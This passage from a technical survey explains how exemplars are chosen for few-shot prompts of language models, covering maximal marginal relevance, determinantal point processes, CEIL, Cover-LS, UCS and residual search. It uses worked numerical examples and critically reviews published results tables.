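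Exemplar order can also change accuracy, so Ye and colleagues reran code-davinci-002 on one pool with five random orders per query. MMR stayed ahead on all three benchmarks. Its lead over nearest neighbours was 2.4 points on ECQA but only 0.8 on GSM8K (69.4% against 68.6%), about as much as the results varied between orders.

Ye and colleagues did not include a zero-shot prompt in their selection test, so the test can't show whether the models needed exemplars. *EXPLORA* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2024) tested the later GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that MMR beat nearest-neighbour selection on three reasoning benchmarks and did worse on two, with no difference larger than two points.

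### Choosing λ

Ye and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, again with code-davinci-002 and BERTScore:

| Benchmark | λ = 1.0 (nearest neighbours) | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 66.8% | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| ECQA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| E-SNLI | 75.6% | 76.6% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 75.5% |

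MMR works best with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 0.6, and the range of good values is narrow. On GSM8K, it is barely better than nearest-neighbour selection when $\lambda$ is 0.4 or 0.8. When $\lambda$ is 0, MMR selects only for exemplars that differ from one another, and it does worse than random selection (64.6%).

These values come from the test questions. The columns for 1.0 and 0.5 are identical to the nearest-neighbour and MMR results in the main comparison, and Ye and colleagues mention no separate validation set. (They say the sweep used only one pool, which is hard to reconcile with figures that match the averages over four.) Using the sweep to pick $\lambda$ would undermine the main result, but they say they did not tune it. They chose it so that the two terms of the formula varied by about the same amount, which gave 0.5 everywhere except in one setting with code-davinci-001, where it gave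 2/3. The main comparison is fair if we take them at their word. The advice to use 0.5 to 0.6 is less secure because nobody had yet checked it on fresh questions.

Balancing the variation makes sense because only differences between candidates affect the ranking. Suppose the best candidates all have similarities of 0.60 to 0.65 to the query, but their similarities to the chosen exemplars range from 0.3 to 0.9. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty then almost entirely determines the ranking. A different encoder or candidate pool can spread the scores differently and so need a different $\lambda$. *In-Context Ability Transfer for Question Decomposition in Complex QA* (2023) chose its $\lambda$ on held-out questions and reports it as 7, presumably a misprint for 0.7.

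### Different questions or different skills

Ye and colleagues wanted exemplars with complementary reasoning. They found it hard to judge whether two solutions complement each other, so they used diversity as a proxy, arguing that dissimilar exemplars are more likely to show different skills. They measured similarity using only the questions, because the query has no solution yet.

Similarity between exemplars can be a poor guide to whether they show the same reasoning. The cafeteria problem needs a subtraction and then an addition. A problem about passengers getting off and on a bus looks different but shows the same reasoning, while an apple problem that needs a percentage looks similar but shows something new. Ye and colleagues did not report whether the sets that MMR chose covered more operations than the nearest neighbours did, so the link between their mixture experiment and their selection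 test remains an assumption.

Making exemplars differ can also waste space in the prompt. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara, 2026) shows the exemplars that MMR chose for a question about the return on shares bought at a discount. The first was nearly the same question with different numbers. The second asked how many zeros there are at the end of 50!, which wasn't redundant but seems unlikely to help with the question about shares. Closer matches were probably available, since the pool, from the MathQA benchmark, had almost 30,000 problems, many of them built on shared templates.

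Li and colleagues ran eight open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks with five exemplars. Averaged over the models, top-k selection beat MMR on every benchmark. On MathQA, top-k raised accuracy by 11.2 points over zero-shot prompting, and MMR raised it by 4.6. They suggest that when a pool contains near-copies of the query, the most similar exemplars already show the whole procedure. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 throughout, following Ye and colleagues, but measured similarity with a different encoder, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ may explain some of MMR's deficit.

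Diversity helps more when a query has several parts and each exemplar shows only some of them. Xiao and colleagues tested this on GeoQuery, where a model turns questions about geography into database queries. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.5% with four random exemplars, 62.8% with four nearest neighbours and 71.1% with four chosen by their average-based version of MMR. The other two models tested the same way, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, gained 9 and 11 points from diversity. On GSM8K, by contrast, the same rule was within a point of nearest neighbours on all three models, and random exemplars did about as well. A model that already knows how to add and multiply doesn't need exemplars that cover both operations, but it does need to see each piece of a notation that is new to it.

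Some researchers have tried to measure the skills directly. In *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), a language model rewrites each question as a description of the skills it requires, and the method selects the nearest neighbours among these descriptions. On Spider, a database-query benchmark, this beat selection by the original questions even when the rewriting model had only four annotated examples instead of the usual 16. In *SALA* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each question into a sequence of operations, such as "arithmetic" or "algebra", and the method picks the exemplars whose sequences align best with the query's. On average over four reasoning benchmarks and three models, it did better than the other selection methods tested. Both methods match exemplars to the query's reasoning but don't penalise repetition, so they improve on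 MMR's relevance term and leave out its diversity term. MMR could use either score, since it works with any measure of similarity.

### The number of comparisons

Top-k selection compares the query with each of the $n$ examples in the pool. MMR also compares the examples with each other. For $m$ queries, Ye and colleagues computed $mn$ scores between queries and examples, plus $n^2$ scores between examples, which they could reuse for all queries. A pool of 512 requires 262,144 scores between examples, or about half that many if the score is the same in both directions.

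The cost of comparing exemplars with each other depends on the score used. If the score is the probability of the query, scoring all the pairs in one pool would cost about $520 at the GPT-3 prices that Ye and colleagues quote, on top of the cost of comparing exemplars with the queries. Comparing embeddings costs very little.

With embeddings, the computer can also skip the full table of pairwise similarities. After each pick, it compares the new exemplar with the remaining candidates and keeps each candidate's highest similarity to any exemplar chosen so far. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about $k$ times as much work as top-k selection. Choosing eight exemplars from 512 takes about 4,100 comparisons per query, compared with 512 for top-k selection. This is the only practical method for large pools. One of the pools Li and colleagues used had 97,467 examples, and its full table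 would hold 9.5 billion numbers.

### Reranking a short list

Applying MMR only to the examples that already score well on relevance takes less computation. Carbonell and Goldstein did this with documents, using their rule to reorder a list returned by a search engine. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) do the same with exemplars in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*. To choose $k$ exemplars, they retrieve the $3k$ nearest neighbours and select from them with MMR. For eight exemplars, the list has 24 candidates and only 276 pairs. The short list should also exclude exemplars as remote as the 50! question. But if the pool contains 24 rewordings of one question, the list may contain nothing else.

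Kapuriya and colleagues compared MMR with nearest neighbours on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) or what kind of answer a question needs (TREC). They used three open models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two similarity measures, one based on shared words and one on embeddings. Of the 24 combinations, MMR was better in 15, equal in two and worse in seven. They report six of the improvements as statistically significant. MMR usually worked best with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above and with at least seven exemplars, which fits its purpose, because a longer prompt has more room for repetition.

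Unlike Ye and colleagues, they tuned their settings on validation data. But they tuned the number of exemplars separately for each method, so many of the comparisons do not isolate the effect of diversity. On CoLA, Phi-2 used one exemplar with nearest neighbours by shared words and ten with MMR. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, was 0.324 with nearest neighbours and 0.353 with MMR, and the nine extra exemplars may account for the difference. Tuning also favoured MMR, because they could choose from 60 combinations of $\lambda$ and $k$ for it but only six values of $k$ for nearest neighbours.

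One of the 15 improvements cannot come from diversity. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Phi-2 used a single exemplar with both MMR and nearest-neighbour selection by shared words. MMR picks the nearest neighbour first, so the two prompts should have been identical, but the F1 score was 0.565 with MMR and 0.550 with nearest neighbours. Several of the other improvements are smaller than this one.

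## How does a determinantal point process choose a whole set?

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability model that assigns a probability to every possible set of exemplars, whereas maximal marginal relevance scores one candidate at a time. The probability is higher when the members of the set are relevant to the query and unlike one another.

DPPs come from quantum physics, where they describe fermions, particles such as electrons that cannot share the same state. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) used them to summarise groups of news articles. A good summary needs important sentences that don't repeat one another, and a good prompt may likewise need useful exemplars that don't repeat one another.

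A DPP starts from a table $L$ of similarities, in which the entry $L_{ij}$ is the similarity between examples $i$ and $j$ of the pool. For a set $S$, the smaller table $L_S$ keeps only the rows and columns that belong to members of $S$. The probability of the set is

$$P(S)=\frac{\det(L_S)}{\det(L+I)}.$$

Here $\det$ is the determinant, a single number computed from a square table, and $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator equals the sum of $\det(L_S)$ over all possible sets, so the probabilities add up to 1. Because it is the same for every set, only the numerator matters when comparing sets.

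### A squared volume

For two exemplars with similarity $s$, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2.$$

If the two embeddings are arrows of length 1, they span a parallelogram with area $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, and the determinant is the square of that area. The area is 1 when the arrows are at right angles and shrinks toward 0 as they approach the same direction. Candidates A and B from the MMR example have a similarity of 0.95, which gives an area of about 0.31 and a determinant of 0.0975. With three or more exemplars, the determinant is the squared volume of the solid they span.

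*Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known DPP method for exemplars, describes the determinant as the volume. The determinant is actually the squared volume, but this doesn't change the ranking of sets, because a larger volume also has a larger square.

Because the determinant depends on the square of the similarity, two embeddings that point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1, have a determinant of 0, the same as exact duplicates. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) avoids this by rescaling similarities to run from 0 to 1.

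### Adding relevance

So far the query plays no part. To bring it in, the DPP multiplies the length of each arrow by the exemplar's relevance score $r_i$, so that a more relevant exemplar adds more volume. Each entry of the table becomes $r_i L_{ij} r_j$. If $\tilde L$ is the new table, then

$$\det(\tilde L_S)=\Big(\prod_{i\in S} r_i^2\Big)\det(L_S),\qquad \log\det(\tilde L_S)=\sum_{i\in S}\log r_i^2+\log\det(L_S).$$

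Taking the logarithm splits the score into a relevance term, which depends on each exemplar separately, and a diversity term, which depends only on the similarities between exemplars. For a pair, the score is $r_i^2\,r_j^2\,(1-s^2)$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the relevance of each exemplar and $s$ is their similarity to each other. The table gives this score for pairs of candidates A, B and C, using their similarity to the query (0.90, 0.88 and 0.70) as the relevance.

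| Pair | Score | Relevance term | Diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.061 | −0.47 | −2.33 |
| A and C | 0.361 | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| B and C | 0.333 | −0.97 | −0.13 |

A and B are the two most relevant candidates, but their pair has the lowest score because they are nearly the same question. The DPP gives the highest score to the pair A and C, which MMR also chose with $\lambda=0.5$.

A DPP can also compare sets of different sizes, but in this example the result is a useless prompt with no exemplars, because the empty set scores 1 by convention and A alone scores 0.81. The empty set is the most probable whenever all the relevance scores are below 1, since each added exemplar then shrinks the volume. To get a prompt of $k$ exemplars, a method has to compare only sets of that size.

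### Finding the best set

Even 100 candidates give about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ sets of 16, far too many to try. A method can't judge each candidate separately either, because the volume that a candidate adds depends on the rest of the set. In *An Exact Algorithm for Maximum Entropy Sampling*, Ko, Lee and Queyranne (1995) proved that finding the set of a given size with the largest determinant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is both exact and fast on large cases. They were studying where to take measurements in fields such as meteorology, which leads to the same mathematical problem. Exact methods have improved, but the one from Hu, Sremac and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Maximal Determinant Principal Submatrix via Hadamard's Inequality and Conic Relaxations*, is still meant for small and medium-sized cases.

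Exemplar selectors therefore use a greedy search. They start with the most relevant exemplar and repeatedly add the candidate that raises the log-determinant the most:

$$\underset{i\notin S}{\arg\max}\;\Big[\log\det(\tilde L_{S\cup\{i\}})-\log\det(\tilde L_S)\Big].$$

The volume of the solid that the arrows span is its base times its height, and the determinant is the square of that volume. Adding an arrow therefore multiplies the determinant by $d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the new arrow's height above the space spanned by the earlier arrows. At each step, the search only needs to find the candidate with the greatest height.

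In the example, the squared heights start as the squared relevance scores: 0.81 for A, 0.774 for B and 0.49 for C. The search takes A first. B's arrow lies close to A's, so its squared height drops to 0.076, while C's drops only to 0.446. The search then takes C, and 0.81 × 0.446 gives the 0.361 in the table.

Chen and colleagues found a fast way to do this. After each pick, their algorithm computes each remaining arrow's length along the newly covered direction and subtracts the square of that length from the arrow's squared height. Picking $k$ exemplars from $n$ candidates takes on the order of $k^2n$ operations. In their tests on thousands of items, the algorithm ran about 100 times faster than an earlier implementation of the same greedy search.

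The greedy search can miss the best set. Suppose candidate P has a relevance of 0.90 and candidates Q and R have 0.88 each. P has a similarity of 0.70 to both, and Q and R have a similarity of 0 to each other. The search picks P first and ends with a pair that scores 0.32, although Q and R together score 0.60. Chen and colleagues call the theoretical guarantees for greedy search relatively weak, but *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) reports that its sets are often close to the best ones in practice.

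### How this differs from MMR

Like MMR, a DPP with greedy search adds exemplars to the prompt one at a time, but it measures redundancy differently. MMR penalizes a candidate only for its similarity to the chosen exemplar it most resembles, while a DPP compares the candidate with all the chosen exemplars together.

Suppose the prompt holds two exemplars with a similarity of 0. One candidate has a similarity of 0.71 to both, and a second has 0.71 to one and 0 to the other. MMR gives both candidates the same penalty. But the first candidate's embedding is a linear combination of the two exemplars' embeddings, so adding it makes the determinant of the similarity matrix 0. Adding the second candidate gives a determinant of 0.5.

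A blend of two others may be less redundant among exemplars than among recommended films. If one exemplar shows addition and another shows multiplication, a problem that needs both might be the most useful exemplar of all, yet the DPP could give the set of all three a score of zero. Kulesza and Taskar point out that a DPP can only represent negative correlations, so a pair never scores higher than the product of its members' separate scores. A DPP can therefore penalise overlap, but it cannot represent two exemplars helping more together than apart, which is the effect Ye, Iyer and colleagues were looking for when they proposed MMR.

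### CEIL: learning which sets help

The scores in the example come from raw embeddings, which measure similarity rather than usefulness. CEIL, a method by Ye, Wu and colleagues, trains the embeddings so that the DPP gives high scores to sets that help a language model. Like EPR, it learns from the model's own answers, but it scores whole sets instead of single exemplars.

As in EPR, the product of a query's embedding and an exemplar's embedding gives the relevance. CEIL also uses the product of two exemplars' embeddings as their similarity. The DPP combines them with a setting $\lambda$ for the balance:

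$$\log\det(L'_S)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i\in S} r_i+\log\det(L_S).$$

In CEIL, a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to relevance because the formula divides by it. This is the opposite of MMR, where a $\lambda$ of 1 means that only relevance counts. With the numbers for A, B and C, CEIL selects A and C when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the near-duplicates A and B when it is 0.05. The switch happens at about 0.08. Ye, Wu and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each task.

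To train, CEIL retrieves 100 similar examples for each training question and draws 50 random sets of 16 from them. A language model scores each set by the probability it gives to the correct answer, the same way EPR scores a single exemplar. With up to 44,000 training questions, this can take 2.2 million prompts, each with 16 exemplars. EPR scored about as many prompts, but with one exemplar in each.

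The scores rank the 50 sets for a question from best to worst. CEIL then compares the sets in pairs and adjusts the encoders until the DPP ranks them the same way. For a better set $S^+$ and a worse set $S^-$, the loss is

$$\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\log P(S^-)-\log P(S^+)}{c}+\xi\right\},$$

where $c$ is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability that the DPP gives to any of the 50 sets. The margin $\xi$ is the difference between the two sets' ranks, divided by 50. Suppose $c$ is 4, $S^+$ ranks first and $S^-$ ranks 26th, so that the margin is 0.5. If the DPP puts $S^+$ ahead by 1, the loss is −1/4 + 0.5 = 0.25. It reaches zero only when the lead grows to 2. For two sets with neighbouring ranks, the margin is 0.02 and a tiny lead is enough. The loss uses only differences between log-probabilities, so the denominator $\det(L+I)$, which would be expensive to compute for a large pool,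 cancels out.

For each query, CEIL uses its trained encoders to retrieve the 100 nearest neighbours, then runs the greedy search on them. It puts as many exemplars into the prompt as fit, up to 50, with the most relevant next to the query.

### CEIL's results

Ye, Wu and colleagues tested CEIL on 12 datasets with GPT-Neo, the 2.7-billion-parameter model that EPR used. The datasets cover sentiment, paraphrase, inference between sentences, commonsense questions, factual questions, and translating English into code or formal commands. None is a maths benchmark. The table shows five of the datasets and the average over all 12. "Top-k" and "untrained DPP" both use embeddings from BERT, a standard encoder, with no further training.

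| Dataset | Random | Top-k | Untrained DPP | EPR | CEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.5% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| GeoQuery | 33.9% | 66.8% | 70.7% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| MTOP | 7.3% | 52.1% | 53.1% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| SMCalFlow (calendar commands) | 8.9% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 54.3% | 60.7% |
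| Average of 12 | 30.68% | 45.65% | 45.43% | 53.37% | 56.76% |

CEIL beat EPR on all 12 datasets, by 3.4 points on average. The untrained DPP did no better than top-k selection, so preferring dissimilar exemplars gave no average gain when the embeddings had not been trained to reflect which exemplars help the model.

Random exemplars beat every other method on CommonsenseQA, including CEIL by more than 5 points, or about 65 of the 1,221 questions. Ye, Wu and colleagues suggest that the pool may not contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions. That could explain why retrieval doesn't help, but not why it does worse than random selection.

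The comparison has other weaknesses. The results come from validation sets, and the paper mentions no separate data for choosing $\lambda$. If Ye, Wu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the same questions, some of the lead over EPR, which has no such setting, would come from tuning. They also did not include a zero-shot prompt, so it is unclear how much GPT-Neo needed exemplars on the classification tasks.

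### Does the gain come from the set or the encoders?

Unlike EPR, CEIL trains its encoders on sets of exemplars and uses a DPP for selection. To separate the effects of these two differences, Ye, Wu and colleagues ran both top-k and DPP selection with each method's encoders. The table shows their results averaged over the six datasets in that test.

| Encoders | Top-k selection | DPP selection |
|---|---|---|
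| BERT, no further training | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| EPR | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| CEIL | 60.3% | 60.7% |

Full CEIL beat EPR by 4.0 points on these datasets. CEIL's encoders with plain top-k selection gained 3.7 of those points, and choosing a diverse set at test time added only 0.4. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on prompts that, like the final ones, contain many exemplars instead of one.

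The DPP could make little difference here because it was choosing up to 50 exemplars from only 100 candidates. When Ye, Wu and colleagues gave it 800 candidates, the average over a partly different group of six datasets rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. Selecting exemplars for the 1,101 questions of SST-5, a sentiment dataset, took 118 seconds with 800 candidates and 36 seconds with 100, compared with 30 seconds for top-k. On most datasets, the search rarely picked an example outside the 200 nearest.

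Training on sets also depends heavily on EPR, whose weights Ye, Wu and colleagues use to initialize CEIL's encoders. When they started from BERT instead, CEIL scored 41.3% on MTOP, below the 52.1% that top-k selection reached with untrained BERT. Learning which of two sets is better is apparently too hard for encoders that haven't first been trained to find useful single exemplars.

Drawing CEIL's training sets at random from the whole pool, instead of from each question's neighbours, lowered its MTOP score from 67.4% to 56.6%, and scoring 10 sets per question instead of 50 lowered it to 62.4%.

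The trained encoders also worked with other language models, so each model doesn't need its own retriever, but they mostly failed on other kinds of task. Apart from tasks about inference between sentences, a retriever beat untrained BERT only on tasks similar to the one it was trained on, so each new task would need its own training data. *PromptRefine* (2024) has since used a similar DPP to select exemplars for Indian languages with little training data.

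### Queries that combine several parts

Complementary exemplars should help most when no single exemplar covers the query. For example, to translate "organize an event with my manager" into a command, the model may need one exemplar that creates an event and another that looks up a manager. Ye, Wu and colleagues tested such queries with Codex (175 billion parameters). In the "new structures" test, the structure of the correct output does not occur in the pool. In the SMCalFlow tests, each query combines calendar events with a company's organisation chart, and the pool has only 8, 16 or 32 examples that combine the two.

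| Test | Top-k (BERT) | EPR | CEIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, ordinary split | 91.8% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| GeoQuery, new structures | 87.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 69.6% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| SMCalFlow, 8 combined examples | 40.8% | 35.6% | 42.8% |
| SMCalFlow, 16 combined examples | 46.7% | 38.6% | 48.1% |
| SMCalFlow, 32 combined examples | 49.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

In the last three rows, CEIL beat untrained nearest neighbours by only 2.0, 1.4 and 5.6 points. Ye, Wu and colleagues highlight its gains over EPR, which reach 7 to 9 points in those rows, but EPR did worse there than untrained nearest neighbours. With no combined examples in the pool, CEIL scored 1.7%. Ye, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CEIL's retriever had seen combined queries during its training, so the test doesn't show that it can handle combinations that are new to it.

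Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, took a more direct route. Instead of asking for exemplars that differ from one another, their method, Cover-LS, looks for exemplars that together contain the pieces of the answer. It works in three steps:

1. A smaller model, fine-tuned on the training set, guesses the output program. The guess may be wrong as a whole but still contain the right pieces.
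2. Cover-LS breaks the guess into "local structures", which are connected fragments of the program, and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. For each fragment not yet covered, it adds the most similar training example that contains the fragment. It then removes all examples with the same program structure from the pool, so that no two exemplars repeat each other.

A simpler version, Cover-Utt, covers the words of the query and needs no guess. Levy and colleagues compared the two versions with top-k selection and an untrained DPP, using code-davinci-002 and 24 exemplars. Each figure in the table is based on 100 test questions and averaged over three random seeds.

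| Method | GeoQuery, new structures | GeoQuery, longer outputs | SMCalFlow, 0 combined | SMCalFlow, 8 combined | SMCalFlow, 32 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 78.0% | 64.3% | 17.0% | 34.0% | 50.3% |
| Untrained DPP | 81.2% | 74.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% | 59.7% |
| Cover-Utt | 82.1% | 73.7% | 35.3% | 51.0% | 69.7% |
| Cover-LS | 85.3% | 72.7% | 0.3% | 53.3% | 73.5% |

Cover-LS gained up to 23 points over top-k selection, and with four exemplars it did about as well as top-k selection with 24. Its performance collapsed when the pool had no combined examples, because the fine-tuned model got none of those queries right and its guesses could not guide the selection. Choosing exemplars that covered the query's words still worked.

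The untrained DPP helped a lot in Levy and colleagues' experiments but had no effect on average in those of Ye, Wu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Levy and colleagues' queries needed several exemplars. Another is that they measured similarity between exemplars by the fragments in their programs, which reflect what the exemplars show more directly than the question embeddings Ye, Wu and colleagues used.

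### Choosing a set before the queries arrive

A DPP can also pick one set for a whole task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Representative Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning with Two-Stage Determinantal Point Process*. They first use a DPP over sentence embeddings to reduce the training set to 200 examples with varied meanings. They then measure each example's influence, which is how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer on a sample of other questions. A second DPP selects exemplars that have a high average influence and help with different questions.

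With eight exemplars, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX averaged 80.5% over six text-classification tasks using this method, compared with 75.9% using a DPP over meanings alone and 72.6% using random exemplars. The gain over random selection was larger for the much smaller GPT2-XL, which went from 50.9% to 65.7%. Nearest-neighbour selection for each query did better still, but a fixed set took about a third as long for 5,000 questions. Oddly, the second DPP's formula squares the average influence, so a harmful exemplar counts as much as an equally helpful one.

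*Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a DPP to choose which unlabelled examples a person should label. Its method, LM-DPP, scores examples by familiarity instead of relevance, with higher scores for text that has lower perplexity under the language model. The DPP balances this score against diversity. Each query's prompt then includes its nearest neighbours from the labelled examples.

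With 100 labelled examples, LM-DPP averaged 65.8% over nine tasks on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 69.7% on LLaMA-2-7B. The best competing method scored 64.7% and 68.6%. These gains of about one point are hard to tell from chance because results varied by about two points between runs.

Familiarity alone was a poor guide on some tasks. On DBpedia, a topic classification task, GPT-J scored 79.5% when examples were chosen only for familiarity and 90.7% when they were chosen only for diversity. Wang and colleagues also found that choosing the least familiar examples lowered accuracy substantially. Active-Prompt, by contrast, selected the maths questions on which the model was least certain. The two results don't necessarily conflict. LM-DPP measures how unusual an example's wording is, while Active-Prompt measures how much a model's answers disagree, and a plainly worded problem can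 still be hard to solve.

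## How do other methods search for a good exemplar set?

MMR and DPPs reduce repetition among exemplars, but a varied set can still miss much of what the pool or the query contains. By itself, neither measures whether the model answers better with the chosen set. Some methods therefore choose exemplars that cover the pool or the query, and others test sets on the model and keep those that improve its answers.

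### Covering the pool or the query

Auto-CoT, a 2022 method for building prompts with worked solutions, uses embeddings to group the pool's questions into one cluster for each exemplar the prompt will hold, then takes a typical question from each cluster. The model writes the solutions when prompted with "Let's think step by step", so nobody has to annotate them. Some of these solutions will be wrong, but taking exemplars from different clusters makes it less likely that they all contain the same mistake.

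Vote-k, which Su and colleagues proposed in the same year, chooses which examples a person should label. Each example votes for its nearest neighbours, and its vote counts for less once some of those neighbours have been chosen. The chosen examples therefore come from different crowded parts of the pool.

Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) proposed covering the query instead. Their coverage score extends the recall part of BERTScore from one exemplar to a set $S$:

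$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_i\max_{e\in S}\max_j\cos(q_i,e_j).$$

The method matches each query token $q_i$ to the most similar token $e_j$ in any of the chosen exemplars. For the cafeteria problem, one exemplar might match "uses 20 for lunch" and another "buys 6 more". Adding a near-copy of either exemplar would barely raise the score, so the method avoids repetition without a separate penalty.

### UCS: estimating what a set leaves unseen

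Unseen Coverage Selection (UCS), from Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, measures coverage of the pool with a statistical method for estimating how many species a sample has missed. It works in four steps:

1. The language model that will answer the queries reads each pool question, and UCS averages the model's internal activations into one embedding per question.
2. UCS re-expresses each embedding as a mixture of learned building blocks and clusters the mixtures. An example that resembles no other becomes a cluster of its own.
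3. For a candidate set $S$, it counts the clusters that appear in the set, $K(S)$, and the clusters $f_s$ that appear exactly $s$ times.
4. It estimates how many new clusters would turn up in a further sample $t$ times as large as the set, and adds this to $K(S)$:

$$\Phi(S)=K(S)+t\,w_1f_1-t^2w_2f_2+t^3w_3f_3-\dots$$

The weights $w_s$, between 0 and 1, shrink the later terms. When $t$ and all the weights are 1, ten exemplars from ten different clusters score 10 + 10 = 20. Ten exemplars that cover four clusters once and three clusters twice score 7 + (4 − 3) = 8. UCS adds a multiple of $\Phi$ to the score of another selector, such as a DPP, because $\Phi$ doesn't measure relevance.

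The species method assumes a random sample, but an exemplar set is chosen deliberately. The score also can't distinguish between two sets that each draw on ten different clusters. In practice, it mainly penalizes repetition.

Xin and colleagues tested UCS with ten exemplars on three datasets for classifying user requests by intent. Averaged over three models and the datasets, UCS added 2.1 points to vote-k, which they used to pick one fixed set, and 0.6 points to a DPP that chose a set for each query. The DPP had little to gain. For Qwen2.5-7B on CLINC150, its ten exemplars already came from 9.6 different clusters on average, and UCS raised this to 9.9.

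It is unclear what the clusters represent. With Qwen2.5-7B on the banking dataset, one cluster held 8,970 of about 10,000 examples, although the dataset has 77 intents. With vote-k on CLINC150, UCS chose only examples that were alone in their clusters. On Llama-3.2-3B, two simpler bonuses for rare clusters each did about as well as UCS on one of the three datasets, a different one for each bonus.

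The evidence on reasoning is limited. The largest gain, 12.5 points on a puzzle about shuffled objects, represents only five more correct answers out of 40. The largest model in the study was Gemma-2-9B, on which UCS added at most 1.2 points to any selector. Only a side test included zero-shot prompting. In that test, Llama-3.2-3B scored 34.7% on banking requests without exemplars, 73.2% with ten exemplars chosen using UCS, and 65.9% with 20.

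### Rebuilding the query from its exemplars

In November 2026, Li and colleagues proposed that a set is good if a weighted sum of its exemplars' embeddings comes close to the query's embedding, which they treat as a stand-in for everything the answer requires. Finding the best such set is NP-hard, so they use a greedy procedure, Residual Explanation Search (RES). It picks the exemplar most similar to the query, subtracts the part of the query's embedding that this exemplar accounts for, and looks for the best match to the remainder.

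Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for percentages and one for subtraction, and the query is (0.8, 0.6). The candidates P = (0.96, 0.28), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1) have similarities to the query of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.60, so top-k selection would take P and Q. RES also takes P first, which leaves a remainder of about (−0.10, 0.34). Q now scores −0.10 and R scores 0.34, so RES takes R, which covers subtraction. RES scores each candidate only on how well it matches the part of the query that the chosen exemplars don't yet cover. MMR can also reward an exemplar for differing in ways unrelated to the query, like the problem about 50! in the earlier example.

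The table adds RES to the earlier comparison of top-k selection and MMR on eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It shows the average gain over zero-shot prompting, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Random | Top-k | MMR | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 2.7 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 3.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| SUBJ (opinion or fact?) | 7.5 | 23.6 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| SST-2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
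| SST-5 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| QNLI | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| StrategyQA | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

RES beat MMR in 34 of the 56 pairings of model and benchmark, but its average lead never exceeded 0.8 points, and plain top-k beat RES on six of the seven benchmarks. These results give little support to the idea that a set is good because it can rebuild the query. Li and colleagues present RES as a way to test that idea, not as a better selector.

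Selecting exemplars by similarity can miss necessary facts on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. One question asks whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a World War II battle. Top-k selection found exemplars about Apollo missions and the moon, but none named the ship. The question doesn't contain the facts needed to answer it, so no measure of similarity to the question can find them.

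### Trying sets on the model

A more direct way to test a set is to put it in the prompt and count how many held-out validation questions the model answers correctly. Each test takes one model call per question, so a search can try only a few of the possible sets.

Searching for a good exemplar set resembles what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces many slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts and wants to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate set is an arm, a pull means running the model on the validation questions with that set, and the payout is the accuracy.

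EXPLORA, the 2024 method, searches the sets by a heuristic rule and stops after ten rounds. Its successor is CASE, from Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*. CASE saves calls by predicting the accuracy of sets it has not tried:

$$\rho(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\bar{s}_i,$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average similarity of exemplar $i$ to the validation questions and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that CASE learns from its trials. Each trial therefore also gives information about every other set that shares an exemplar with the one tried.

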